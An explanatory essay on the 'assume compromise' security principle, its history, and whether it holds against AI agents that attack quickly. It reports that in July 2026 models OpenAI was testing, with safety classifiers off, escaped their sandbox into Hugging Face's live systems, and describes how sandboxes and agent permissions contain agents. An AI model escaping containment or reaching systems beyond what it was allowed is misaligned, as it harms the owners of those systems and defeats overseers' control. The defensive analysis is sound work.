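# The "assume compromise" principle in security, and whether it holds against AI systems that attack at machine speed

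## How intrusions, AI agents and sandboxes work

"Assume compromise" (or "assume breach") is the computer security principle that engineers should design and run a system as though an attacker already controlled part of it, so that one failure does not lead to the loss of the whole system. Engineers developed most of the practices based on it in response to human attackers. AI models can now find and exploit software flaws without a person operating them, and in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Judging whether the principle holds against such an attacker requires knowing how a break-in usually unfolds and what an AI agent and its test environment consist of.

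### An intrusion at a small firm

In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a firm's customer database, which holds names, addresses and orders. The firm has 200 staff, who work on laptops. Customers log in through a website, and anyone on the internet can reach the server behind it. Two administrators look after all of these systems, including a backup server.

MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, sorts their aims under 14 headings. Five of them cover most of what happens at the firm: getting in, gaining higher privileges, stealing credentials, moving to other machines and taking the data. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a similar intrusion at a large federal agency in 2024. The attackers entered through a public-facing server, then moved to a web server and a database server, and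 the agency didn't notice for three weeks.

The attacker first needs a foothold, meaning a machine or account they control. At the firm, the website's software has a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on the server. A prompt update would have fixed it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends in *Network security fundamentals* updating by default, as soon as possible and ideally automatically. The federal agency had 11 days between the public disclosure of its flaw on June 30, 2024, and the attackers' first use of it on July 11. They used it again on a second server on July 24, when the agency was still within its official deadline for patching. Automated probing for a way in leaves traces in a web server's logs, which can reveal an attacker this early. CISA found such traces, but only when it investigated afterwards.

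The program that serves the firm's website runs under an account with few rights, so the attacker next tries to become an administrator of that server. CERT NZ's *Lifecycle of a ransomware attack*, a New Zealand government guide, describes this step as often combining stolen passwords with further flaws in the operating system or applications. Updates help again here, as does an allowlist, which lets only approved programs run. Many organisations also install endpoint detection software, which watches each machine for suspicious activity, but an attacker with administrator rights may switch it off. The shutdown is itself a clue, so CERT NZ tells defenders to give high priority to any machine whose protection suddenly stops.

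An administrator of a machine can often read the credentials on it (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to other systems). Last week one of the firm's two administrators logged in to the web server to fix a fault, using the account that opens every other machine, and a usable copy of her credential is still there. CERT NZ advises administrators to use separate accounts on separate computers, cut off from ordinary workstations, which would have kept her credential out of reach. Failing that, a second login factor such as a code on her phone would make the stolen password much less useful. Detection is hard because a login with the right password looks like any other login. The attackers in the federal case mainly tried passwords in bulk, which is easier to detect because it tends to leave a trail of failed attempts.

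The next stage is lateral movement, in which attackers move from one compromised machine or account to others. They often do this outside working hours, and they do much of it with tools built into the operating system, so that no unfamiliar software appears. They look for backup servers and the control panels of security products as well as for data. A firewall between the web server and the rest of the firm's network could stop the attack here, because a stolen password for the backup server is useless from a web server that cannot connect to it. The firewall also records the connections it refuses, and it is very unusual for a web server to start trying to contact every machine in the building. In practice this stage overlaps with the two before it, since each new machine may hold credentials for the next.

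Finally, the attacker reaches the database and copies it out. Two limits would have hindered this. The website looks up one customer at a time, so its database account doesn't need permission to export everything, and the database server doesn't need to send data to the internet. A request for every record, or a very large transfer at three in the morning, would stand out to anyone watching.

CISA's account ends before this last stage and lists no theft of data. The intrusion ended after the database server raised a set of alerts on July 31, and the agency's staff isolated that server and called for help. The endpoint software had already raised an alert on the first server on July 15, but nobody saw it. The web server had no endpoint software. Unlike a firewall rule, a tool that reveals an attacker is useful only if someone monitors it.

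### How defenders divide the work

Security teams commonly speak of prevention, detection, response and recovery. These match the Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover functions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework (NIST, 2024). The framework's other two functions, Govern and Identify, cover policy and knowing what an organization owns. Prevention includes measures such as updates, permissions and firewalls, which make an attack fail or keep it small. Detection means finding the attack and working out how far it has gone.

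Response comes next, and it goes badly without rehearsal. The federal agency had a response plan but had not tested it for a long time. The plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders, so CISA could not see all the logs at first and had to wait for a change-control board to approve its monitoring tools before installing them. Defenders can also act too early. CERT NZ advises them to find out everything an attacker can access before removing the attacker, because attackers who see eviction coming have rushed to do their damage first. If the firm cleans its web server but overlooks the administrator's stolen account, it warns the attacker and leaves them a way back in.

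Recovery restores what the attack damaged. NIST recommends keeping at least one recent copy of the data offline, testing that it can be restored, and checking its integrity before relying on it. With such a copy, the firm could restore its destroyed customer database, but the attacker would still have the 200,000 stolen addresses.

Least privilege, a common preventive measure, means that each person and program has access only to what the job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains it together with its usual companion, default-deny, under which the system refuses any access that the policy does not explicitly grant. A list of forbidden actions, by contrast, lets through anything its writer did not think of. At the firm, a sales clerk can open a customer's record but cannot export the database, and the website's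 account cannot read payroll.

Network segmentation divides a network into smaller ones and controls what passes between them. A firm might put staff laptops on one, the website on a second, the database on a third, and the administrators' computers and backups on a fourth. It can then let the website request records from the database while blocking every other internet-facing system from connecting to the database. Segmentation and restricted permissions both shrink the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach from one compromised part. Both also depend on people setting them up correctly and maintaining them. A hurried administrator who grants "full access for now" undoes the restrictions, and the firm's network diagrams would not show the change.

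Even diligent updating, by contrast, cannot close a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. NIST's glossary entry *Zero-Day Attack* requires that the flaw was previously unknown, while Google's threat analysts count a flaw if attackers exploited it before a public fix existed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's definition and reports 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in business software and equipment, including 21 in security and networking products, which firms buy for protection. The true numbers are presumably higher, since the count covers only flaws whose exploitation somebody detected and disclosed.

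The flaw at the federal agency was already public when the attackers first used it there, so it was not a zero-day, and a quicker update would have kept them out. If it had been a zero-day, the agency would have had no update to install. Faced with a zero-day, the firm's administrators could do everything right and still lose control of the web server. What happened next would depend on permissions, segmentation, and whether anyone was monitoring the systems.

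### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it acts on some of the text it produces. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), but the working descriptions are similar. In one of the shortest, the software developer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

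The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a connection to the company's email. The model writes a request to use one of these tools. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This cycle, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing and adjusting, continues until the model finishes the task or needs to check with a person.

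Suppose the firm asks an agent to email every customer whose order is late. The agent queries the database, gets an error because someone has renamed a table, searches for the new name and tries again. Nobody wrote those middle steps in advance. This ability to get around obstacles is most of what makes agents useful, but it worries security engineers because it can also lead them to try to get around a permission that somebody withheld on purpose.

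What an agent can do at the firm therefore depends on more than the model. Anthropic lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. A mistake that would be a nuisance from an agent that can read one folder could expose the whole database if the agent had the administrator's credentials. An attacker can also try to cause such a mistake by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming email, in the hope that the model will follow them. This is called prompt injection.

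Least privilege is the obvious remedy, but it is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A conventional program does a fixed set of things, so its developer can specify in advance what access it needs. An agent receives its task as a written request, and the access it needs depends on that request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in a code-hosting service. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have no other access to the service. If the next request is to summarize the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The researchers say that working out such policies securely is still an open research problem when the agent may already have read untrusted text. Many agents are deployed with broader access than any single task needs.

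### What a sandbox is, and why tests run without the usual safeguards

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Programmers have long used sandboxes for software they do not trust, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them to test what AI agents can do. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup in which the model runs outside the sandbox. A control program, also outside, sends the model's requested commands in and collects the results. The sandbox confines the agent's actions only if every action takes place inside it.

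AISI describes three kinds of isolation: tooling, host and network. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps code in the sandbox from taking over the machine it runs on. A container does this by separating a group of programs from the rest of the system, though they still share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, and AISI chooses this option for high-risk tests. Network isolation controls traffic, especially outgoing traffic. An agent with full control of a virtual machine can still do little to the outside world if no message can leave the machine.

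Cutting the internet connection entirely is the simplest policy, but many realistic tasks require the agent to install software from public collections online. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI (2026) let agents fetch packages only through a proxy, an internally hosted program that connected to the internet for them and kept copies of what the public collections offered. This is a reasonable trade-off, though the sandbox's isolation then depends partly on the proxy.

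OpenAI runs models in these sandboxes with fewer restraints than in its products. In the products, classifiers (programs that look for dangerous use) help keep a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, and the model declines many requests. For ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, OpenAI left the production classifiers off and used models that were less likely to refuse. The company said it did this to estimate the most a model could do, so that it could learn what safeguards the model would need before release.

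A model that refuses every task scores zero regardless of its ability. Safeguards based on that score would be too weak, because a user who later got around the refusals could use the model's full ability. The drawback of reducing refusals for testing is that the model is least restrained while it is being told to break into things. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models in the July 2026 tests also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that accompany OpenAI's products. That left only the sandbox and whoever was monitoring it to contain the models.

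## What the principle says and where it came from

### Three claims

"Assume compromise" can mean three things, which writers often conflate. The possibility claim is that an attacker might take over any part of a system, however well its owners look after it. The present-tense claim is that some part is probably compromised now. The design rule is that engineers should design each part as though the others were compromised.

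For the firm with 200 staff and a customer database, the possibility claim implies that its web server may contain a flaw that nobody there knows about. The present-tense claim implies that an intruder is probably inside the firm's systems now. Under the design rule, the engineers let the web server fetch only one customer's record at a time, whether or not anyone has broken into the server.

Hardly anyone disputes that a network could be compromised. The claim that it already is compromised is an estimate, and its truth varies from network to network and from week to week. A competent investigation can make it look very unlikely for a particular firm, though a careful intruder might escape notice. The rule that systems should be designed as if they were compromised is advice, so an investigation that finds nothing doesn't refute it. Whether to follow it depends on what the precautions cost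 and what losses they would prevent.

The rule can therefore be sound even when the claim that a system is already compromised is false. Suppose attackers take over the firm's web server once every ten years on average and stay for three weeks each time, which is how long the intruders at the federal agency went unnoticed. The chance that the server is compromised on a random day is about 0.6%, but the chance of at least one takeover in five years is close to 40%. An engineer would be right to restrict the server before any takeover, because a new restriction can't bring back records that an attacker has already copied.

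Builders reason in the same way when they put up a firewall without believing that anything is burning. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history of the subject, traces the word "firewall" to the 18th century, when it meant a wall between a room likely to catch fire, such as a kitchen, and the rest of the building.

Taken literally, the rule would stop the firm from working, because the database has to answer requests from something. Engineers apply it by limiting what each part can request from the others and checking what they can. They still have to trust some parts, and deciding which ones is one of the harder problems with the principle.

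Official wording doesn't always separate the claims. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), describes a model that assumes a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". This combines a strong form of the possibility claim with the present-tense claim, and readers who doubt the second claim about their own network may reject the design advice too. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US government's standard account of the subject, uses safer wording. It says that machines on a company network should always "act as if an attacker is present", which doesn't require anyone to believe that one is.

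### Limiting damage in shared computers

The possibility claim and much of the design rule are older than the internet. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published in 1975 by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, is about large computers that many people shared, where the intruder might be a legitimate user. Testers had tried to break into many such systems and had always succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that this was hard to fix because a secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

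"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offers eight design principles for making flaws fewer and less serious, since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". It recommends one of them, least privilege, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but also because it tells designers where to put the internal barriers. Another principle, separation of privilege, is closer to the modern rule. If a mechanism needs two keys held by different people or programs, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

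They were much less confident about a ninth idea, compromise recording, which means accepting that an intruder may get in and making sure the owner finds out. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. They warned that computers rarely offer this assurance, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records of it.

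Nowhere did they estimate how many systems had intruders in them at the time. Their argument didn't need the number.

### The case against the perimeter

By the late 1980s many organisations had replaced shared computers with their own networks, some with tens of thousands of machines, and had begun connecting them to the internet. Their usual defence was a firewall between a trusted inside and an untrusted outside. Bill Cheswick, who built such a gateway at the telephone company AT&T, described the result in 1990 as a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre. In 1994, participants in an internet standards workshop worried that firewalls encouraged lax security behind them.

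Securely configuring thousands of dissimilar machines was more work than most organisations could manage. Spending a limited budget on one well-kept boundary was therefore reasonable, and Spencer and Pizio don't call the perimeter's defenders naive. But the approach depended on attackers staying outside.

The Jericho Forum, a group of security chiefs from companies such as BP and Royal Mail, formed in 2003 to argue that this dependence had become untenable. Much of their case was commercial. In *Visioning White Paper*, written for the group, Bleech (2005) objected to organising security as concentric walls around a private network when companies were outsourcing work, sharing data with partners and using the public internet to save money. Such walls make little sense when many of the people who need access work for other companies. One founder, Paul Simmonds, compared the border to a sieve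 that keeps out the lumps. He recalled that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca's firewall had about 2,500 undocumented rules, and that he did not know what they were for.

In its 2007 "commandments", the Jericho Forum required every device to be able to maintain its security on an untrusted network, and wanted individual systems and data to be able to protect themselves. This applies the design rule by assuming that the network is compromised. The group kept a basic role for boundary firewalls and asked for protection in proportion to what was at risk.

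In 2001, Jon Measham of Royal Mail coined one of the principle's terms, "de-perimeterised", after thinking about cash canisters that stain the banknotes with ink when forced open. The canisters illustrate the principle because their designer assumes the robbery will succeed and makes sure the robber gets nothing of value. This let banks use lighter cash machines and put them in more places.

Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced the group's closure, calling de-perimeterisation an established fact and the group's mission accomplished. They may have been right about what security specialists believed, but the claim was premature for actual networks. Seven years later, Rose and colleagues still described a tradition of perimeter defence that gave users broad access once they were on the internal network. As a result, they wrote, unauthorised lateral movement was one of the biggest challenges for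 US federal agencies.

### Zero trust and the NSA in 2010

In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) called the alternative "zero trust", the name that stuck. Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, credited the Jericho Forum in a note. He was concerned less with changing business than with trusted people who steal. His main example, Philip Cummings, worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and a criminal ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002, when a customer of one of the bureaus noticed. The thefts affected about 30,000 people.

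A firewall at the network's edge cannot stop someone like Cummings, whose access was genuine. Kindervag proposed that firms stop treating any network as trusted, secure every connection regardless of where it came from, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA's work on protecting national security systems, made the best-known public statement of the principle three months later. Fox News reported that she told a conference that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed, and that the agency must assume none of its components was safe. The trade magazine eWeek dated the speech to December 16 and said the agency was taking "some old advice".

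At the same event, Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA, went further and described compromise as an existing fact. He said that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every one of any consequence. The news report doesn't identify the inspectors or the systems, and McConnell by then led the intelligence business of a consultancy, so his remark is weak evidence about networks in general. Plunkett's advice about how to build systems doesn't depend on McConnell being right.

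### Red and blue teams at Microsoft

By its own account, Microsoft had already made the idea into a programme. A post about its security teams retrospectively dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (November 2014) announced a white paper on the practice and said the work had gone on for many years without most customers knowing of it.

Microsoft defines assume breach as treating applications, services, identities and networks, including its own, as insecure and already compromised. This is a broad form of the design rule, but most of the work Microsoft describes is practice in detecting and responding to attacks.

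Two groups of staff carry this out. The red team attacks Microsoft's live cloud systems with the methods real intruders use, without warning the engineers who run those systems, but avoids customers' data and applications. The blue team defends the systems without knowing whether an intrusion is an exercise, so it has to gather evidence, work out how far the intruder has gone, evict them and repair the damage. Afterwards the two teams tell each other everything and look for what the defenders missed.

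In iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, John Walton, a security manager for Microsoft's Office 365 service, said that in these exercises his red team tracks the average time it needs to reach its target, while the blue team tries to shorten the average time to detection and recovery. If the blue team hasn't caught the red team within a set period, the red team triggers a response on purpose so that the blue team still gets practice. Walton wanted recovery to take hours, or days at most. He gave no figures in the article for how far the averages had fallen, so it is better evidence of how Microsoft applied the principle than of how well it worked.

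In 2016 the company added a green team to remove whole classes of weakness that the attackers kept finding. One was passwords and keys that developers had left in program code, where an intruder could read them and use them to move on to other systems. The green team wrote a software library that made it easier for developers to keep those secrets in a restricted, monitored store. Keeping secrets out of code takes this route away even from an attacker whom nobody has noticed, which a faster response cannot do.

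### From slogan to government guidance

In a 2020 account written for NIST, Rose and colleagues turned zero trust into an architecture. They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request when the network is "viewed as compromised". A policy engine decides whether a given user on a given device may reach a resource, and another component opens or refuses the connection.

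They use an airport to explain how zero trust differs from a perimeter. Passengers go through one checkpoint and then move freely around a departure area where everybody counts as screened. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protecting. At the firm, the database would no longer accept a connection just because it came from inside the building. It would check who was connecting, from which machine and for what purpose.

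The NSA's guidance followed in February 2021 and made "assume breach" one of three guiding principles of zero trust. The agency tells defenders both to deny access by default and to log and inspect what happens. In one of its examples, someone plants malicious code in a popular network device before the customer buys it. The device would be fully trusted on a traditional network, but on a zero trust network it has few privileges, and a default-deny rule would probably block its attempts to contact its controller. Most devices contain no such code, but buyers can't tell which ones do, so it is worth restricting all of them. The example is hypothetical, and the agency gives no measurements with it.

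The NSA also warned that administrators may tire of always assuming a breach is under way, and that the benefits drop sharply if they stop applying the approach consistently. That is a reason to build as much of the rule as possible into permissions and network layout, where it doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance.

### Zero trust, defence in depth and resilience

Zero trust is narrower than assuming compromise, although the NSA calls it an "assumed breach" model. It governs requests for access, whereas assuming compromise also leads a firm to keep a backup offline and rehearse its response to an attack. A firm can also adopt zero trust without assuming compromise, for example by buying a product to make all its access decisions and never asking what would happen if an attacker took over the product. SecurityWeek's summary of the NIST work repeats its warning that subversion of the policy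 engine would be damaging, whether an attacker with the right credentials did it or a legitimate user did it by accident. The possibility is not remote, because Google's analysts have counted zero-days in security products.

Defence in depth means having several controls, so that others make up for one that fails. Microsoft (2019) describes it alongside its assume-breach posture, and the two work well together but address different problems. A firm with two firewalls and an email filter in front of its office network has depth, but if all three fail, the attacker can go anywhere on the network. A single firewall between the web server and the database adds only one layer, but it limits the harm from a server that has already been compromised. A firm also has much less depth than its number of layers suggests if the same administrator's password controls all of them.

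Resilience is the ability to keep working through trouble, such as a flood, or to recover from it. If the firm copies its database every minute to a second building, the data can survive a fire, but an attacker with the administrator's password can delete both copies. Assuming compromise would lead the firm to ask who can destroy the backup as well as where it is, and to keep one copy that the administrator's account can't reach. Zero trust doesn't replace resilience practices, and Rose and colleagues state that it needs them to be effective.

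### The fatalist misreading and the monitored firm

Some people hear "assume breach" as permission to give up on prevention, and its supporters have sometimes worded it in ways that invite this misreading. "We're assuming breach, so we're not trying to prevent it," Walton said of his exercises. In *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, Shinder suggested in 2016 that companies consider devoting more of their resources to detection and response relative to prevention.

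Neither man's employer had abandoned prevention. In explaining the strategy, Microsoft calls preventing breaches a critical part of any organisation's operations, and in the same talk Walton listed rapid patching among the investments worth making. His remark makes sense as a description of an exercise that starts from a successful break-in, but it is poor advice for a whole company. If prompt updates cut takeovers of a company's web server from one every ten years to one every twenty, its internal barriers, which are also a form of prevention, have to stop intruders half as often.

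A harder case is a firm that fully accepts the claim that intruders are already inside. It buys an excellent monitoring service and hires people to watch it day and night, but it leaves every account with full access to everything because restrictions would annoy the staff. Its managers could cite Microsoft on the importance of detection and sincerely say they assume compromise.

The firm has accepted the belief but ignored the design rule. The blast radius of any account is the whole company, because one stolen password gives access to everything, so the monitoring team must stop every intruder in time. An intruder with full access can also switch off the monitoring or tamper with its records, much as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. The firm's approach also falls short of Microsoft's advice. *Lessons Learned* recommends policies that minimise lateral movement and contain a breach before the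 attacker can steal data. The firm has bought a reactive control, which works only if somebody notices the attack and responds in time. It lacks structural controls, such as restricted permissions and separated networks, which work even when nobody notices.

If the firm instead had strict permissions and separated networks but nobody watching, it would be better off, because an attacker who took over the web server still couldn't export the database or reach the payroll. The attacker could, however, keep looking up customers one at a time, since the website needs that access to do its job. At one request a second, copying all 200,000 records would take a little over two days.

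## The argument for the principle and its assumption about time

The case for assuming compromise has no canonical version, but most versions come down to four premises:

1. Prevention eventually fails.
2. Most of the harm comes after the attacker gets in.
3. Defenders can limit that harm.
4. Defenders can act before the attacker finishes.

Together, the four premises imply that a firm should put part of its effort into what happens after a break-in. Not every measure depends on all four. Managers who doubt that anyone would catch an intruder in time no longer have a reason to pay for monitoring, but they still have a good reason to separate their networks. Only the fourth premise mentions time, although the third also depends on it, less obviously.

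### Prevention eventually fails

In *The Tao of Network Security Monitoring*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich started from the premise that every network can be broken into, because they have too many systems offering too many services and running too many flawed applications.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that each month an attacker has a 0.5% chance of taking over any given employee's account at the firm with 200 staff. Call that chance p and the number of staff n. One employee gets through the month safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one foothold is

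1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63.

That is about 63% a month and nearly 100% over a year. If better training and email filters cut p to a tenth of its value, the monthly chance falls to about 10%, but the yearly chance is still about 70%.

The formula assumes that each employee's account is stolen independently of the others, which isn't true of people who share an email filter and the same software. If all 200 accounts were always stolen together, the monthly chance of a foothold would be only 0.5%, but the attacker would get every account. In both cases, an average of one account is stolen a month.

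In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave an argument about software flaws that doesn't depend on anyone being careless. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. An attacker called Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year, and a defender called Brian can test for 10 million. Paddy finds about one bug a year. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000 bugs, and therefore a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but his stated rates actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his point. With either figure, Brian probably misses the bug Paddy found, despite having ten thousand times as many testing hours.

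This works only while a product has far more bugs than anyone can find, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, now disputes that this condition holds. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. Two releases before, an earlier Claude model had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that human experts can find but the model can't. It concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

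If Mozilla is right, the premise may no longer hold for carefully maintained programs. But the jump from 22 to 271 came with a better model, and nobody knows what the next model will find. Mozilla also concedes that if AI writes more of the code, programs may grow beyond what people can understand and gain bugs as fast as AI can find them.

A more basic difficulty is that the firm, unlike Mozilla, can't rewrite most of the software it runs. *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, observes that a typical organisation has products it bought and can't modify, as well as custom applications nobody understands, so better discovery of flaws mainly gives it a more accurate backlog. Flawless software also wouldn't have stopped Philip Cummings, the help-desk worker who sold credit reports, because his access was genuine. The premise could therefore still hold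 for a firm even if it fails for a browser.

Marc Maiffret, co-founder of the security company eEye, raised a more practical objection in Dark Reading's *Security's New Reality*. He called "assume compromise" partly a new way of marketing security, and said that good network design, configuration and prompt updates still stop the vast majority of attacks. He may well be right about both, but the principle is about the attacks that get through, and a firm that stops 99% of a thousand attempts still lets in ten.

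### Most of the harm comes after entry

MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, points out in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that intruders usually want lasting access, data, a ransom or destruction, all of which take many more steps than the break-in. A ransomware gang can't demand much money for one locked laptop, so it looks for an administrator's credentials that would let it lock the whole network.

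Harm can come later even when the break-in is very fast. In 2001, the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's described an automated intrusion that took less than a minute from first contact to a working back door. The intruder came back later that day to install software for flooding other sites with traffic. According to an article for the RSA Conference, the attacker at the retailer Target explored the network, put spyware on the tills and copied out large volumes of data. Target acted only after a bank employee tipped off a journalist.

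But some harm is immediate. The security writer Winn Schwartau gives the example of a jeweller's shop with a plate-glass window, where a robber with a hammer can reach the valuables as soon as the glass breaks. Another example is Emotet, malware that had infected 1.6 million computers by its takedown in January 2021. According to MalwareTech, it copied each victim's emails and contacts and used them to send convincing messages to more people. The emails were already on the machine where Emotet landed, so it could steal them immediately.

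But the designer largely decides how much an attacker gets at the moment of entry. A firm can, for example, keep its customer records on a different machine from its website. The premise therefore depends less on attackers than on whether a system's builders have separated the entry point from the valuable data. It is false for a firm that runs its database on the web server.

### Defenders can limit the harm

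The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the probability of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". The attacker needs only one route to the target, such as through the web server or a stolen laptop, but every step on that route has to work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm's database has 20 independent routes to it, each with three steps, and that the attacker has a 50% chance of success at each step. Any one route succeeds 12.5% of the time. By the compounding formula, at least one of the 20 succeeds about 93% of the time. Adding a fourth step to every route lowers that figure to about 72%. Removing 15 of the original three-step routes instead lowers it to about 49%. The Cloud Security Alliance calls such removal "path deletion" and considers it the defender's most powerful move because it forces the attacker to search again.

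Some ways of doing this are ordinary. In the hypothetical intrusion at the firm, the attacker found an administrator's credential on the web server. MalwareTech describes a Windows feature that keeps such credentials in an isolated compartment outside the operating system, where someone who controls the machine can't reach them. Another feature gives each computer its own local administrator password, so one stolen password no longer unlocks the others. Most staff computers also don't need to connect to each other directly.

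Other measures make stolen data less valuable. For example, a site can store its users' passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, lists this among his reasons for rejecting the saying that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must be perfect. Neither this measure nor separating a program's privileges removes any flaws, but both reduce what an attacker gains by exploiting one.

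Real networks are messier than this suggests. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* describes most companies' defences as a patchwork built up over fifteen years, full of exceptions and half-finished deployments, where a control may block attacks in one department and only record them in another. A firm that believes it has removed 15 routes may therefore have removed only nine. AI makes the remaining gaps cheaper to find because it can keep testing long after a human attacker would have run out of budget.

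TrustedSec doesn't conclude that the barriers are useless. If two machines have no network route between them, more effort by an AI model doesn't create one. The objection applies to limits that are written down but mostly not enforced, and it is a reason to enforce a few important limits everywhere before buying more. Neither the objection nor the calculation with 20 independent routes accounts for the possibility that several barriers share a weakness and fail together.

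### Defenders can act before the attacker finishes

*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes how intruders have a problem of their own. Each additional machine they take over gives defenders another chance to notice them, so larger intrusions are more likely to be detected.

Noticing helps only if it happens early enough. Schwartau made a formula out of this condition. In a column for Times Higher Education he recalled working it out with a colleague on bar napkins in Warsaw, while their hosts were five hours late. He published it in a journal article, Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, and then in a book, Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*. A system is secure if

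P > D + R.

Here P is protection time, how long the attacker needs to complete the attack. D is detection time, how long the defender takes to discover it, and R is how long the defender then needs to respond and make the system safe. The idea comes from physical security, where a vault is rated by how long it can resist a particular cutting torch.

Suppose an intruder enters the firm's network. The monitoring service takes 16 hours to notice, and the administrators take another 8 to cut off the affected machines and accounts, so D + R is 24 hours. An attacker who needs 48 hours to find and copy the database is halfway through when the firm stops them, but one who needs 5 hours finished 19 hours earlier.

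A firm can satisfy the formula and still lose a lot of data. An attacker who can only look up records one at a time through the website needs more than two days to copy them all. The firm intervenes after 24 hours, well before the attacker would finish, but at one record a second the attacker has already copied 86,400 records.

Schwartau doubted that anyone could measure P for a computer network, so he advised setting it to zero, which leaves the exposure time E = D + R. In one of his examples, a network detects an attack in 10 seconds. Alerting the person on duty takes two minutes, getting them to a keyboard takes five, and fixing the problem takes two more. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Audiences groaned when he asked how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

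Detection accounts for only 10 seconds of that total, and in practice response is often the slow part. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2014 and reported the hijacking to ground control himself. The Swiss Air Force didn't start work until 8 a.m., almost two hours after the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02.

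Companies have similar gaps. MalwareTech describes a process in which analysts must check an alert, raise it as an incident and pass it to other departments, which discuss whether to disconnect anything. This can take days, and the attacker keeps working until somebody contains the intrusion. Faster analysis alone makes little difference. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a system built on language models could analyse a stretch of attack data in under a minute, but human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time.

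The premise was doubtful well before attackers had AI agents, because older evidence suggests that defenders often failed to discover human attackers in time. Farhang and Grossklags examined a public database of breaches and found 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, and defenders discovered only a third of the incidents within 60 days. Only five incidents recorded exactly how long the attacker took to start removing data, and they suggest that data usually left before anyone discovered the intrusion. Five cases are weak evidence, and a database of disclosed breaches will contain few attacks that defenders stopped in time.

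Defenders can reply that they partly control D and R. Some alerts, such as those for credential theft, are rarely false alarms. MalwareTech recommends that these alerts automatically disconnect the machine and lock the account, since an unnecessary disconnection is easy to undo, unlike a ransomed network. If that brought D + R down to ten minutes, the firm would also stop the attacker who needs five hours, but not one who needs five minutes.

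So this premise holds for some pairs of attacker and defender and fails for others, and a firm has to check it again whenever either side speeds up. AI can speed up both. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a 2026 review of the evidence, found no common measure of their speed, and so no demonstrated advantage for either. It does report one gain for defenders at Hugging Face, where AI help cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from days to hours, but this investigation is only part of R.

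### Structural and reactive controls

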